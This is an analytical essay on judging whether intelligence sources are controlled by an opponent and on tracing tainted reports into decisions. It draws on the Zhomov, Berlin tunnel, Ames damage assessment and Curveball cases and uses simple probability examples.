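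An example with invented numbers shows how little a good record proves. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking that a source is equally likely to be honest or controlled. Each report from an honest source has a 90 per cent chance of being correct. Each report from a controlled source has an 85 per cent chance, because his controllers occasionally slip in something false. The source sends ten reports, and all ten prove correct. The chance of this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, if he is honest, and 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 per cent, if he is controlled. The probability that he is honest is therefore

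0.9¹⁰ / (0.9¹⁰ + 0.85¹⁰) ≈ 64 per cent.

Now suppose the assessor has a single report that seriously hurts the opponent, such as the name of one of its best spies. If an honest source has a 40 per cent chance of supplying such a report and a controlled source has a 5 per cent chance, an honest source is eight times as likely to supply it. The report therefore raises the probability that the source is honest from 50 per cent to about 89 per cent. It would take 37 correct routine reports in a row to raise the probability at least as much.

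Even 64 per cent is probably too high, because the calculation treats each report as a separate test. A service building up a source's reputation may decide to pass nothing false for a year, in which case all ten reports would be correct for the same reason.

The result for the report that harms the opponent depends heavily on the assumed 5 per cent chance that a controlled source would supply it. If that chance were 20 per cent, the probability that the source is honest would rise only to 67 per cent. Begoum's view that the Soviets would sacrifice valuable information to build up an important double agent suggests a higher figure. But Ames said after his arrest that nobody in the Soviet military wanted to approve the release of even a worthless document, for fear of being shot for treason a few months later. Orleans also writes that people within the KGB were strongly reluctant to give away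 real secrets. Analysts can also easily misjudge how much a report harms the opponent, who may know that the secret is already lost.

The starting odds matter just as much. If a mole has named the source, the assessor may start with only a 10 per cent chance that he is honest. The same report damaging to the opposing service, which an honest source would have a 40 per cent chance of sending and a controlled source a 5 per cent chance, then raises the chance that he is honest to only 47 per cent.

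An assessor must also distinguish a source's honesty from the truth of his reports. In this example, even a source known to be controlled is right 85 per cent of the time, but the opponent chooses which 15 per cent of his reports will be false. Those reports will tend to concern whatever the opponent most wants to hide, whereas an honest source's mistakes may fall on any subject. A controlled source's accuracy on routine subjects is therefore a poor guide to his accuracy on the important ones.

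### Tests for control and for feed material

Orleans lists six traditional ways to check a source. The agency can compare his reports with those of others, give him specific tasks and test questions, collect information about him, polygraph him, watch him, or ask a source inside the opposing service. In Moscow the CIA could seldom use most of these, because a meeting with a source could last only about four to seven minutes. Redmond thought that without someone inside the opposing service, an agency in that position had to rely on the value of the intelligence, corroboration, and the circumstances of the case, particularly how it began.

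A source inside the opposing service can show most directly whether another source is controlled, because he may know who is. But he is also the kind of person a mole betrays. When Ames named the CIA's sources in the KGB and GRU, he took away its best means of checking the others. According to Risen, he also gave Moscow the CIA's methods for validating agents; a controlled source does much better on a test if his controllers know what it is.

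An assessor can test for control by looking at who decided how the source and the agency communicated. Begoum defined control as the capacity to start, change or stop an agent's behaviour through physical or psychological leverage. He warned against treating it as all or nothing, but thought anyone who controlled an agent's communications controlled the agent to a considerable extent. If a source always chooses the time and place of meetings, and the agency can never question him at length, someone else may be making the arrangements.

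An agency may also keep running an agent after it learns that the opponent controls him. One reason, according to Begoum, is that continuing to run a captured agent may keep him alive. The agency can also study what the opponent chooses to pass through him. The assessor therefore needs to find out when the source's own handlers began to doubt him, as well as when Moscow discovered him.

To spot feed material, the assessor can look for a change in what the source reports on or has access to around the date of the possible compromise, and for important topics that the source ought to know about but never covers. The assessor can also ask which facts would look different if the source were controlled.

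Bruce describes a success for this kind of reasoning in a case that involved a faked fire rather than a double agent. In March 1990 American intelligence reported a fire at a Libyan chemical weapons plant at Rabta. An analyst who had recently taken a CIA course on deception uncovered the hoax using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method that tests the evidence against rival explanations. The Libyans had painted burn marks on the walls, burned tyres to make smoke, and sent ambulances to suggest casualties. The plant was undamaged and still making weapons. The correction was controversial inside the agencies because it exposed their earlier mistake, and anyone who reclassifies a prized source can expect a similar reaction.

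### Aleksandr Zhomov

The CIA had several of these warning signs about Aleksandr Zhomov, a KGB officer it accepted as a source in 1987 and called GTPROLOGUE. The KGB had sent him as a double agent. Orleans reconstructed the case from published accounts, which sometimes conflict, and the main CIA records apparently remain classified.

By then the CIA had lost most of its Soviet sources and badly wanted to know why. The KGB wanted to keep it from suspecting a mole. In 1986 an anonymous writer who claimed to be a KGB officer had sent six letters to a CIA officer in Bonn, blaming the loss of a source on a technical breach of the CIA's Moscow station. The CIA later concluded that the letters were disinformation. Zhomov instead attributed the losses to superb KGB surveillance and to carelessness by the CIA and its sources.

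In May 1987 Zhomov approached Jack Downing, the head of the CIA's Moscow station, on the night train to Leningrad. Zhomov supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow, and he gave Downing recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife. In a long note, Zhomov wrote that he was frustrated with the Soviet system, that his marriage was failing, and that he wanted to go to America.

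He also dictated how they would communicate. Every Friday evening Downing was to park outside one of several restaurants or cinemas and leave his car unlocked. Zhomov would leave documents in Downing's briefcase while pretending to search it for the KGB. He turned up only about once a month, on unpredictable Fridays. The arrangement suited a man with his job, but it meant that the CIA could never question him properly.

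In June he warned that the KGB was about to send a series of false volunteers to the Moscow station. They began to arrive in July and matched his descriptions. He also supplied a complete and accurate list of the CIA sources whom the KGB had arrested in 1985 and 1986 and their fates, but falsely attributed every loss to good surveillance and poor CIA technique.

These reports did the KGB little harm, although they looked damaging. It already had the people on the list in custody or had executed them, and it had sent the false volunteers knowing that Zhomov would expose them. An assessor who counted either report as a damaging disclosure would have become much too confident in Zhomov.

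Zhomov also seemed genuine because he was a KGB staff officer. In a 1971 study, the CIA officer Burton Gerber had found no case of the KGB using one of its own staff officers as a false volunteer, apparently because it feared that the officer might really defect. Many in the CIA's Soviet division came to treat this finding as a rule. Orleans thinks that Ames probably told the KGB about it, which would have shown the KGB that sending a staff officer was an unusually good way to win the CIA's trust.

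Gerber, who by then ran the Soviet division, and Redmond, his deputy, were suspicious of Zhomov from the start. They accepted him anyway, reasoning that he would be valuable if genuine and that otherwise his reports would show what the KGB wanted to mislead them about. The argument was sensible, but to protect Zhomov, the Moscow station ran the false volunteers he had exposed, and they soon took up most of its time. His information also apparently led the CIA to discard reports from a genuine Russian volunteer, Sergey Fedorenko.

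After the first few months, Zhomov supplied nothing that was certain to hurt the KGB. He claimed to have only limited access to information that an officer in his post should have been able to get easily. When counterintelligence officers wanted to ask harder questions, some managers objected that this would "make him mad". His answers to the questions they did send were vague. He said he was saving his best information until the CIA got him out of the country, but he never asked when that would be.

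In November 1989 Sergey Papushin, a former KGB officer who had known Zhomov, defected to the FBI. He recognised Zhomov's photograph and said Zhomov was happily married and devoted to his daughter. This contradicted one of Zhomov's main reasons for wanting to leave, but it did not end the argument over whether he was genuine. By April 1990 the five people at CIA headquarters with access to the case were taking informal votes after each message from him. A majority considered him genuine in only about half of the votes.

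The CIA finally tested Zhomov by offering to get him out of the Soviet Union. An honest volunteer who wanted to live in America would have good reason to accept. If the KGB controlled him, it would have to let one of its officers leave or find an excuse. Zhomov agreed and sent passport photographs. He was to travel through Estonia in July 1990 and take a ferry to Helsinki on an altered American passport, but he never arrived. A man on the Leningrad train, possibly Zhomov, then handed the new station chief's wife a note in which the writer angrily called the passport identity too risky. When the couple reached Leningrad, they saw Zhomov working openly with the team following them. The CIA's Soviet division concluded that the KGB had controlled him from the beginning.

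The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* reports that the CIA paid Zhomov an estimated $1 million. Orleans considers that figure unproven but accepts that the CIA paid Zhomov a good deal of money.

It is also unclear how much Zhomov helped Ames. Orleans found no evidence that he persuaded the CIA to prefer the surveillance story to the possibility of a mole. The KGB may simply have wanted to gain time, and the CIA did not begin to focus on Ames until November 1989. But the CIA's search for a mole had been weak for other reasons, and there is no good way to separate their effect from Zhomov's.

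### The Berlin tunnel

The KGB had protected another mole in the 1950s by leaving alone a Western source of intelligence that it knew about. The CIA and MI6 planned a tunnel about 500 metres long from West to East Berlin to tap the cables serving Soviet military and intelligence headquarters. George Blake, an MI6 officer who secretly worked for the KGB, took the minutes at a planning meeting in London in February 1954, according to Invention & Technology's *The Berlin Spy Tunnel Affair*. He gave the plans to the KGB.

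Engelsberg Ideas' *Traitorous Blake motivated by Cold War convictions* recounts that the tunnel began operating about a month after Blake moved to Berlin in April 1955. The KGB let it run until April 1956, then staged an "accidental" discovery. For almost a year, the CIA and MI6 recorded conversations on lines that the KGB knew they had tapped. They did not learn that Blake had betrayed the operation until he was exposed and arrested in 1961.

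They then had to ask whether the Soviets had planted false information in the recordings. According to CIA's *On the Front Lines of the Cold War*, Richard Helms, a former director of the agency, recalled that officials examined this possibility closely after Blake's arrest and concluded that the intelligence was genuine. Joseph Evans, a former CIA officer who was closely involved with the tunnel, later wrote that neither analysis of the traffic nor independent sources had shown signs of disinformation. Independent sources had also confirmed some of what the analysts first learned from the tunnel. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, reached a similar conclusion in its own review.

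The volume of traffic also makes wholesale fabrication unlikely. The tunnel yielded about 40,000 hours of telephone conversations and six million hours of teletype traffic. Most of the useful information concerned the organisation and location of Soviet forces. To fake all of this, the KGB would have needed large numbers of officers and clerks to pretend to do their jobs for months. If it let the real traffic through, it was giving away a great deal of valuable information. Confirmation from other sources is therefore more persuasive here than it would be for a few reports from one volunteer.

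The KGB also had a good reason not to interfere. Blake said that it put his safety above all else, and The Washington Times (2020) likewise reports that the Soviets allowed the tunnel to be built to protect him. A sudden change in the traffic might have alerted the listeners to a leak, and Blake was one of the few people who knew about the plans. Nobody suspected him in 1955, so the safest course was to change nothing. In 1987, by contrast, the CIA already knew that something had gone badly wrong in Moscow, so the KGB had to offer it an explanation to protect Ames.

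This evidence does not rule out a few planted messages among thousands of hours of real ones. According to the CIA account, nobody can be certain while the KGB's archives are closed. Some evidence has come from the Soviet side through Sergei Kondrashev, who co-wrote a history of espionage in Berlin with the former CIA officer David Murphy and the journalist George Bailey. *Betrayal in Berlin* (Keeley, 2020) identifies Kondrashev as Blake's KGB handler. According to the New York Review of Books, the three worked hard to get documents from both services. Those documents are useful, but outsiders could not search the files themselves, so each service could still choose what to release.

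### Cuba and East Germany

The CIA fared much worse with its agents in Cuba and East Germany. Benjamin Fischer, formerly the CIA's chief historian, argued in a 2016 article, *Doubles Troubles*, that the opponent had controlled practically all of them. *Well that was fast* (2016), a blog post about the article, quotes his charge that the CIA had recruited double agents "on an industrial scale".

The Cuban case came to light in 1987, when the intelligence officer Florentino Aspillaga defected to the CIA. According to the Washington Free Beacon's summary of Fischer's article, Aspillaga said that about four dozen CIA recruits had secretly worked for Havana and passed disinformation to the CIA. Later that year, Cuban state television broadcast a documentary that identified 27 false CIA agents and showed the communications and photographic equipment the CIA had given them.

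This went on for almost three decades, according to Reuters' *Fidel Castro, spy master, bedeviled U.S* (2012), which reports on a book by a veteran CIA analyst. The Free Beacon's figure of 40 years cannot be right, because Fidel Castro had been in power for only 28 years when Aspillaga defected.

The broadcast is strong evidence about those 27 people, since Cuba could hardly have assembled their equipment and stories without getting their help or seizing their belongings. But the broadcast covers only a little over half of the agents Aspillaga described, and Havana had reason to make the CIA look foolish. Begoum had noted long before the broadcast that the Soviets sometimes revealed double agents in the press to get more use out of an operation that was ending anyway. For the remaining cases, the public must rely mainly on Aspillaga and on what American officials later conceded.

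The strongest claims about East Germany come from former officers of the Ministry of State Security, or Stasi, which combined a secret police force with a foreign intelligence service. Markus Wolf, its longtime spymaster, wrote in his memoirs that by the late 1980s every CIA agent who had worked in the country had either been turned or been under East German direction from the start. Wolf had identified a CIA officer in West Germany who recruited East Germans, and had sent him double agents. Two other Stasi officers, Klaus Eichner and Andreas Dobbert, wrote in 2009 that they had detected every CIA operation on East German territory.

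These men were describing their own success, and they could not have known about any agent they never found. A security service can count the spies it caught or turned, but it needs the other side's files to know whether it missed any. The CIA has those files, so admissions from its former leaders are more useful. Gates said that double agents had duped the CIA in both countries. Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, said the problem had lasted for more than 20 years. Neither statement, as the Free Beacon reports it, establishes that every agent was false. It seems safe to conclude that most were false, and quite possible that all the agents in East Germany were.

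According to Fischer, the CIA argued in its defence that the double agents had supplied some good intelligence even while they were controlled. That is probably true, and it helps explain how the deception lasted so long. In Cuba, a defector exposed the problem after the CIA's own checks had apparently missed it for years. Orleans writes that the CIA, prompted by earlier cases, had started developing a formal Agent Validation System by 1987 and introduced it in 1991. After the Ames assessment, Deutch announced another overhaul that would involve analysts and counterintelligence officers in cases from the beginning.

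Fischer's own judgement is not always reliable. He had inside knowledge from working on Soviet affairs at the CIA, but he also had a grievance against the agency, which he sued in 1996, alleging that it had mistreated him for criticising its handling of the Ames case. He later argued that Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet electronics researcher whose information on radar and aircraft the CIA valued in the billions of dollars, was a double agent too. He reasoned partly that another agent who sold the CIA information on Soviet radar, codenamed EASTBOUND, had turned out to be false. But the fact that both men reported on radar is weak evidence that Tolkachev was false, since a service that wants its double agents believed will have them imitate real ones.

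A Soviet record is strong evidence that Tolkachev was not working for the KGB. The National Security Archive (2016), a research group at George Washington University, published the minutes of a Politburo meeting on 25 September 1986. At the meeting, KGB chairman Viktor Chebrikov told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that Tolkachev had been executed the day before and that he had given the enemy very important military secrets. If Tolkachev was working for the KGB, Chebrikov was lying to Gorbachev in a closed meeting about the death of one of the KGB's own agents.

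## Tracing tainted reports into conclusions and decisions

To assess the harm done by a controlled source's reports, an agency has to find out who read them, what those readers then wrote or decided, and whether they would have done anything differently without the reports. In the Ames case, the Damage Assessment Team (DAT) studied the reports of the sources Ames had compromised and asked military intelligence which secret reports had mattered most.

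### Asking the readers

On 12 January 1995 Teresa Roberts, a member of the DAT, met representatives of Army, Navy and Air Force intelligence and of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. She wrote in the CIA memo on the meeting that she had asked them to list the Blue Border reports and sensitive memoranda that had had a major impact on their programmes, policies or doctrine. Blue Border reports, named after the coloured edge of their pages, carried information from highly sensitive human sources to a small number of readers.

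The request covered the Soviet Union, Russia and Eastern Europe from January 1985 to February 1994, when the FBI arrested Ames. Roberts suggested looking at major purchases and policy decisions rather than every report the military had used.

The DIA and the armed services had already listed the reports, and specialists were picking out the significant ones. One DIA officer would collect the results and forward them unchanged to the CIA. If a listed report came from a source Ames had compromised, the DAT would work out its effect with the people who had used it. Those users would also have a chance to comment on the draft assessment.

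Someone at the meeting pointed out that reports were sometimes hard to recognise by their titles. The group discussed this and decided that its approach was right, but the problem was serious. A specialist reading a list in 1995 had to connect a few words about, say, a Soviet missile with something he had read eight years earlier, and perhaps with a colleague's decision. If the colleague had since retired, there might be nobody in the office who would make the connection. A planner who had read only the finished intelligence would never have seen the Blue Border report it drew on, and so could not have listed it.

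Asking about major effects also tends to miss small ones that add up. Suppose forty planted reports each made Soviet fighter research look slightly more advanced. No reader would remember any one of them as important, so all forty could drop off the list, even though together they might have changed the estimate a good deal.

The DAT had reason to accept this risk, because tracing every report through every office that received it would have taken far longer, and most of the reports had probably changed nothing. The DAT's review of the sources' own files could recover some of what the readers had forgotten. But the files would show only what a source had reported, so the DAT still needed the readers to explain what they had done with it.

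### Ninety-five reports without a warning

The DAT identified about 900 reports from 1985 to 1994 and found that many came from sources under Moscow's control. Risen explains that under CIA rules, officers could pass on information from double agents if they stated that the source was questionable. A reader with that warning could treat the report as possible evidence of what Moscow wanted Washington to believe.

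The CIA had sent out 95 reports without a proper warning. Of these, 35 came from sources it believed Moscow controlled, and 60 came from sources it only suspected Moscow controlled. So roughly one in ten of the reports the DAT identified had reached readers who did not know about the CIA's doubts.

It is less clear how many reached a president. In December 1995 Deutch said that at least three did, one from a source believed to be controlled and two from suspect sources. A month earlier Senator Arlen Specter, chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, had said that eleven of the 35 reports from controlled sources went to presidents. Bill Clinton received at least one of them before his inauguration.

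The two men may have been counting different things. Deutch's figure was a minimum, and it seems to refer to reports that CIA staff had used in papers for the president. Specter appears to have counted the raw reports that went to the White House, whether or not anyone used them in a paper. As far as the available accounts show, neither explained the difference publicly. Nobody outside the government can check what each man counted without a list of the reports.

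Specter added that the presidents had not been warned about the sources, even though versions of the reports sent to other agencies had indicated some doubt about them.

### Why officers left the warnings off

Reports officers, who turn a source's information into reports for distribution, made most of the decisions about what to tell readers. They were often the first to see the raw intelligence, and they sometimes knew more about the sources than the officers who met them. Even the CIA's own analysts had to rely on the reports officers' descriptions of sources. If a reports officer left out doubts about a source, readers had little chance of discovering them.

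According to The Michigan Daily's *CIA report* (1995), the DAT found 16 instances in which one officer passed along reports from an agent he knew the Soviets had doubled, without disclosing it. He argued that the information was still valuable and accurate, according to Time's *The CIA*. Other mid-level officers made a similar argument. They thought they had screened out the disinformation and feared a warning would distract officials from good intelligence.

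Their argument deserves some weight. A genuine Soviet document does not become false because a double agent delivered it, and people may not read a heavily qualified report. A defender of the officers also suggested that Moscow had sent some of the material to build up its agents' reputations, in which case much of it would have been true.

But the officers could not know that their screening had worked. They could remove claims that contradicted other evidence, but a competent deceiver would try to avoid such claims. The warning would have mattered most where the officers had nothing to check a report against. Omitting it also kept readers from using their own knowledge to judge the reports. A radar engineer at the Pentagon might well have noticed something odd about a Soviet technical document if he had known to look.

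The officers were also under pressure from the Pentagon's research and purchasing staffs, who constantly demanded raw Soviet military intelligence as quickly as possible. Benjamin Fischer thinks the CIA's Soviet division went on using doubtful sources because it had lost its real ones and still needed to produce reports.

Powers proposed a darker motive. He argued that if the reports had stopped, the president would have asked what had happened, and the CIA would have had to admit that its best spies in Russia had disappeared and that it did not know why. The motives given by the officers who sent out the reports are enough to explain what they did, and Powers conceded that there was no proof against the former directors that would stand up in court. But an uninterrupted supply of reports would have helped to hide the loss, whatever anyone intended.

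After the Soviet division's chief reports officer left the post, his successors at first continued to omit warnings. Richard Kerr, the CIA's deputy director in 1991, recalled that suspected double agents had supplied some Soviet military documents from 1988, so the agency had debated whether they were authentic. The CIA sent the documents to the Pentagon anyway.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Activities* (1997) dates the first suspicions about tainted sources to 1986. The committee criticised the CIA for doing little afterwards to check whether the remaining sources were truthful. It concluded that the operations directorate had "either failed to inform or misinformed" its readers about reports from sources that it knew or suspected were under hostile control.

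A properly labeled report could also lose its warning after it left the CIA. By 1993 the agency had begun to attach warnings, including one on a report about Russian anti-aircraft capabilities. Unnamed Pentagon sources told Time that Air Force officials valued this report because it supported their case for the F-22, a stealth fighter program then expected to cost $73 billion. The sources said the officials cut the warning from the summary they sent to Deutch, who then oversaw weapons buying at the Pentagon. If their account is true, an assessor who checked only the CIA's copy would have recorded that the readers had been warned.

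### The twelve officers

Frederick Hitz, the CIA's inspector general, recommended holding twelve people responsible, including the former directors Webster, Gates and Woolsey. Deutch decided each case by his own standards, requiring a specific failing and a job that had given the person a direct opportunity or duty to act.

According to the figures in Deutch's October 1995 statement, he took no action against five of the twelve. He reprimanded the only one who still worked for the CIA, reprimanded or warned four former officers, and barred two others from future employment, saying he would have dismissed them if they had not already left. The heaviest reprimand reportedly went to the Soviet division's former chief reports officer.

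Deutch did not punish the three former directors because he found no evidence that they had known about the unlabelled reports. In a joint letter, they said their subordinates had never told them. They also complained that Hitz's office had reviewed the Soviet division in 1991 without pointing out the problem, and said they had not seen that review. A CIA spokesman confirmed that Webster's office had received it.

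Senator Bob Kerrey, the committee's vice-chairman, thought the directors should have known. *Bogus reports to White House heap new shame on CIA* (Cornwell, 1995) quotes his view that the CIA could not otherwise recover its credibility with people who relied on it for "billion-dollar and life-and-death decisions". Kerrey had a point about incentives, because under Deutch's standard a director who never asks whether his best sources are reliable is safer than one who asks and fails to act on the answer. But punishing a director for something no one told him would not have established which reports were false, and the assessors needed the officers who knew most about that to be willing to talk.

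### Effects on plans, research and arms control

In December 1995 Deutch gave Congress a fuller account of what the tainted reports had changed. The CIA had been reluctant to publish the statement, which appeared only after a dispute with the Senate over how much to release. According to Deutch, Moscow had tried to convince the United States that it was still a superpower with strong military research. The DAT reviewed a number of weapons purchases and found that the effect of the tainted reports was negligible in some programmes and "measurable, but only on the margin" in others.

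The DAT singled out three cases. Controlled sources had influenced a late-1980s report on American general purpose (non-nuclear) forces. They had also influenced analyses that led planners to change logistics and the location of bases across whole theatres of war. And they may have caused analysts to overrate Soviet and Russian research on cruise missiles and fighter aircraft. Public accounts do not explain how much the plans changed, what the changes cost, or whether anyone later reversed them.

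The DAT's finding on arms control was more reassuring. It found no major instance in which Moscow had manoeuvred American or NATO negotiators into giving up a military capability, or into accepting inspection terms they would otherwise have refused. Moscow did have an opportunity, because Ames had given it American intelligence papers prepared for the negotiations on long-range nuclear weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. Soviet negotiators could have used these papers to learn what the Americans knew and worried about, and the KGB could have shaped its planted reports to match.

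The word "major" leaves room for smaller effects. Still, arms control was plausibly harder to corrupt than research estimates. The Senate committee's description of the checks under the second nuclear arms reduction treaty, START II, includes satellite pictures, intercepted signals, on-site inspections and exchanges of data as well as human sources. Analysts could have compared a planted report about the number of missiles in a silo field with a photograph of the field, but they could not have checked a report about a missile that existed only as a design in this way.

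The effect of false reports is also difficult to separate from the effect of missing true ones. Deutch said that the loss of genuine sources had made it harder to see how far Russian military technology was declining, how Mikhail Gorbachev stood with Communist hardliners, and what Boris Yeltsin intended on nuclear proliferation. If analysts overestimated Russian strength in 1990, they may have believed a controlled source who exaggerated it or lacked an honest source who would have reported the decline. Withdrawing the planted reports corrects only the first error. Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996) attributes the overestimate to tainted reports and disinformation, which is probably too simple.

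It is also unclear why Moscow would have wanted to look stronger than it was. Cornwell suggests that it may have hoped to make the United States waste money, copying what Washington was doing to the Soviet Union. Powers objected that the American military buildup had helped to bankrupt the Soviet Union, so Moscow would have hurt itself by encouraging more of it. He raised the possibility that the KGB was working against Gorbachev by making his attempts to end the arms race look insincere, but offered no direct evidence. The disagreement affects the search for false reports, because an assessor who assumes that Moscow always wanted to seem strong will look hard at reports of new weapons and may miss a planted report about Kremlin politics.

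### The dispute over weapons spending

When Deutch first briefed Congress on 31 October 1995, Specter said that planted information had caused the Pentagon to buy weapons it didn't need. The Michigan Daily reported that he spoke of "millions" of dollars, while Risen and others reported "billions". Members of Congress pointed to the F-22. In another case, suspect sources had supplied documents on a Soviet anti-aircraft missile with an apparently new capability, and the Pentagon had responded with expensive work on aircraft radar. Larry Combest, who chaired the House intelligence committee, cautioned that "nothing has been proven".

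Pentagon officials disputed the charge and had good evidence in the case of the F-22. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spies' Lies* reports that the aircraft's development began in the early 1980s, before Ames started spying. An official who had worked on it said its design was based on specific and unchallenged knowledge of Soviet fighters. Donald Yockey, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer in the late 1980s, said he had relied more on military intelligence than on the CIA and had been under pressure to cut spending. When the F-22 went into full development, the Pentagon reduced its capability, which would be unlikely if planted reports had been driving the programme.

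The largest increase in defence spending also came too early for Ames to have influenced it. According to the Monitor, the budget in 1985 was about double that of 1980 and levelled off afterwards, and Ames made his first offer to the Soviets in April 1985. But a planted report could still have led to bad purchases within a level budget or helped to prevent a cut. The F-22 programme began before Ames started spying, but a tainted report could still have helped to keep it going in 1993, as Time's story about the missing warning would suggest.

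By mid-November, the Pentagon's review, under DIA director Kenneth Minihan, had found no case in which tainted intelligence "in and of itself" had shaped a policy or purchase. James Clapper, Minihan's predecessor, told the House committee that the reports had affected no such decisions, and Haver agreed. The State and Defense departments later completed their own preliminary studies. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, both concluded that the reports had played no significant role in any decision on policy, doctrine or budgets.

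Asking whether a report decided something by itself can lead a reviewer to a very different conclusion from asking whether the decision would have been the same without it. In an invented example, planners will buy a new radar if they think there is at least a 55 per cent chance that a Soviet missile can defeat the old one. From satellite pictures and intercepts, they estimate the chance at 50 per cent. Then a human source reports that the missile can defeat it. The planners judge that such a report is one and a half times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which raises their estimate to 60 per cent, and they buy the radar.

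Most of the case for the purchase rested on other evidence, but without the report the buyers would have kept the old radar. If the other evidence had already put the chance at 80 per cent, the same report would have raised it to about 86 per cent without changing the decision. To tell these situations apart, a reviewer has to return to the original decision and work out what the evidence supported without the report. It is unclear from public accounts whether the Pentagon's reviewers did this.

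Deutch's position lies between Specter's and the Pentagon's. He denied that the controlled reports had determined any policy, but told Congress that they had played a substantial role in the debate. This is compatible with the Pentagon's finding that no purchase depended on tainted intelligence alone. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that the reports had played no significant role, unless the debate did not affect what the Pentagon did.

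The officials who denied any effect had a stake in the answer. Several had approved the programmes in question or led the agencies that used the reports. The Monitor notes that senior officers had traditionally pressed military analysts to justify new weapons, which would make their own reviews of those justifications less convincing. But Specter was running for president, and he gave his larger figures within hours of a five-hour briefing, before the Pentagon had examined any particular purchase.

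Specter later cited a defence official's estimate that the Pentagon had spent about $200 million on speeding up purchases. This is the most specific figure in the dispute, but it is second-hand and nobody has published the calculation behind it. If it is roughly right, the Pentagon did waste money, but far less than the billions in the headlines. The Monitor attributed the estimate of billions to the CIA's own report. That attribution was probably a mistake, because it does not fit Deutch's account of marginal effects.

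The Pentagon had many other sources of information about Soviet weapons. At a hearing in December 1996, printed as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *DCI Wrap-Up* (1997), Deutch said that somewhat less than 10 per cent of his budget went on human intelligence. That small share makes it less likely that a few dozen unlabelled reports misled the Pentagon about the whole Soviet arsenal. Spending is only a rough guide to influence, however, because a stolen design can reveal details that satellites can't photograph.

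### The reports nobody reviewed

When Deutch published his fuller account, Specter and Kerrey replied that the extent of the damage was still unknown. The DAT had not reviewed all the intelligence from suspect sources. It had asked the military about purchases, doctrine and war plans, but it had left the State Department out of its study. This was a considerable gap because the department's diplomats would have been among the most likely users of planted reports about Soviet politics.

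The State Department's later study partly filled the gap, but the committee called both departments' work preliminary. In its January 1997 report, the committee said it would keep investigating and that the full damage "may in fact never be known". If either department completed a final study, it does not appear to be public.

Even a complete review of the reports could not have traced some of their effects. An official might have read a tainted report in 1988, formed a view of Soviet intentions, and repeated it in meetings for years without remembering where it came from. The official might also have reached the same view without the report. No register of documents can show whether the report made the difference, and by 1995 the official probably could not have said either.

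### Recalling a report

To recall a false report, the office that issued it has to trace every version it sent out, and its notice must identify the report clearly enough for recipients to find their copies. The recipients must then mark or withdraw those copies, look for anything they wrote using the report, and warn their own readers. This last step is the hardest, because the issuing office usually has no list of what others have written using its reports.

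Deutch gave the DAT's findings to other agencies so that they could control the damage. It is unclear from the public record whether the CIA formally recalled any of the 95 reports. Recalls of reports used in the American case for war with Iraq are better documented. The sources of those reports were fabricators, who make up information for their own reasons, without necessarily working for an opposing service.

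The best-known source of tainted reports is an Iraqi chemical engineer whom American intelligence called Curveball. He sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile factories for biological weapons. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, but they passed on what he said. The DIA's human intelligence service distributed almost a hundred reports from him without trying to validate them.

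In October 2002 the American agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, a conclusion that relied heavily on Curveball. There had been warnings about him well before then, but most concerned his unstable behaviour more than his truthfulness, and the analysts who worked on Iraqi weapons discounted them. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described the mobile factories to the United Nations Security Council. The United States invaded Iraq the following month, and its searchers never found the factories.

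The CIA recalled Curveball's reports in May 2004, fourteen months after the invasion of Iraq. The recall could correct the files, but it came too late to affect the decision to invade. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story.

In another Iraqi case, the warning came early enough but did not stop the government from using a fabricator's claims. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, had introduced the DIA to a defector who also described mobile laboratories. The New York Times (2004) reports that the DIA had identified him as a fabricator by May 2002, but his material still appeared in government documents and speeches. It helped support the October estimate, five months after the warning, and Powell's speech, nine months after it.

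A fabrication notice can fail because it is sent separately from the report. An analyst who opens the report months later will not see the notice unless someone has attached it. A reader who remembers the notice may not realise that an unnamed defector in a draft speech is the source it was about. The military specialists faced a similar difficulty in 1995 when they tried to recognise Blue Border reports by their titles.

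Ignoring the notice also made Curveball more convincing than he should have been, because the defector's report seemed to confirm his story. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the mobile factories exist, and that each man is three times as likely to describe them if they exist as if they don't. If the two reports are independent, together they raise the chance to 90 per cent. Withdrawing the defector's report should lower it to 75 per cent, and withdrawing Curveball's as well should return it to 50 per cent. If the analyst recalls one report but leaves the estimate at 90 per cent, the estimate still relies on the recalled report.

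Controlled sources can create the same false agreement on purpose. If one office in Moscow writes the reports of three agents, an analyst who doesn't know this may count the agents as three independent witnesses. The assessor therefore also has to recheck reports from honest sources that analysts believed because a controlled source had said the same thing.

A fabricator's reports are simpler to recall than a controlled source's. Once an agency knows that a source made up his story, it can withdraw everything that depends on his word. A controlled source has usually supplied much true information, which a complete recall would also withdraw. The agency may do better to reissue his reports with an accurate description of the source, so that readers can judge which parts they can confirm elsewhere.

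### Labelling and review after 1995

Deutch's main remedy for the missing warnings was a new Customer Review Process for sensitive reports from human sources. He assigned it to the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint estimates for the American agencies. The aim was to tell readers more about the sources without intruding too far into the operations. In December he said the CIA had to tell its readers when it suspected that Moscow controlled a source, check whether that source's reports had influenced any decisions, and decide what to do if they had.

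An independent review leaves less of the decision about labels to the officers who produce the reports, who may be judged by how many they produce. But it works only if those officers disclose their doubts to the reviewers. It also doesn't stop a reader from deleting the warning when he summarises the report for his boss, as the Air Force officials reportedly did.

Deutch also told managers to judge officers by the quality of the agents they recruited instead of the number, and ordered better record-keeping, which should make it easier to find out later who had received a report. At the December 1996 hearing he said that analysts now helped to plan operations. By January 1997, according to the Senate committee, the CIA had revamped its procedures for distributing reports from sensitive sources.

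These changes did not ensure that analysts knew enough about every source. In early 2004 intelligence officials told The New York Times that they had followed "standard practice" by not disclosing the Iraqi defector's connection to the exile group. The labels introduced after the Ames case were meant to warn readers about hostile control, but a reader with no reason to suspect it might still want to know that a source came from people campaigning for a war.

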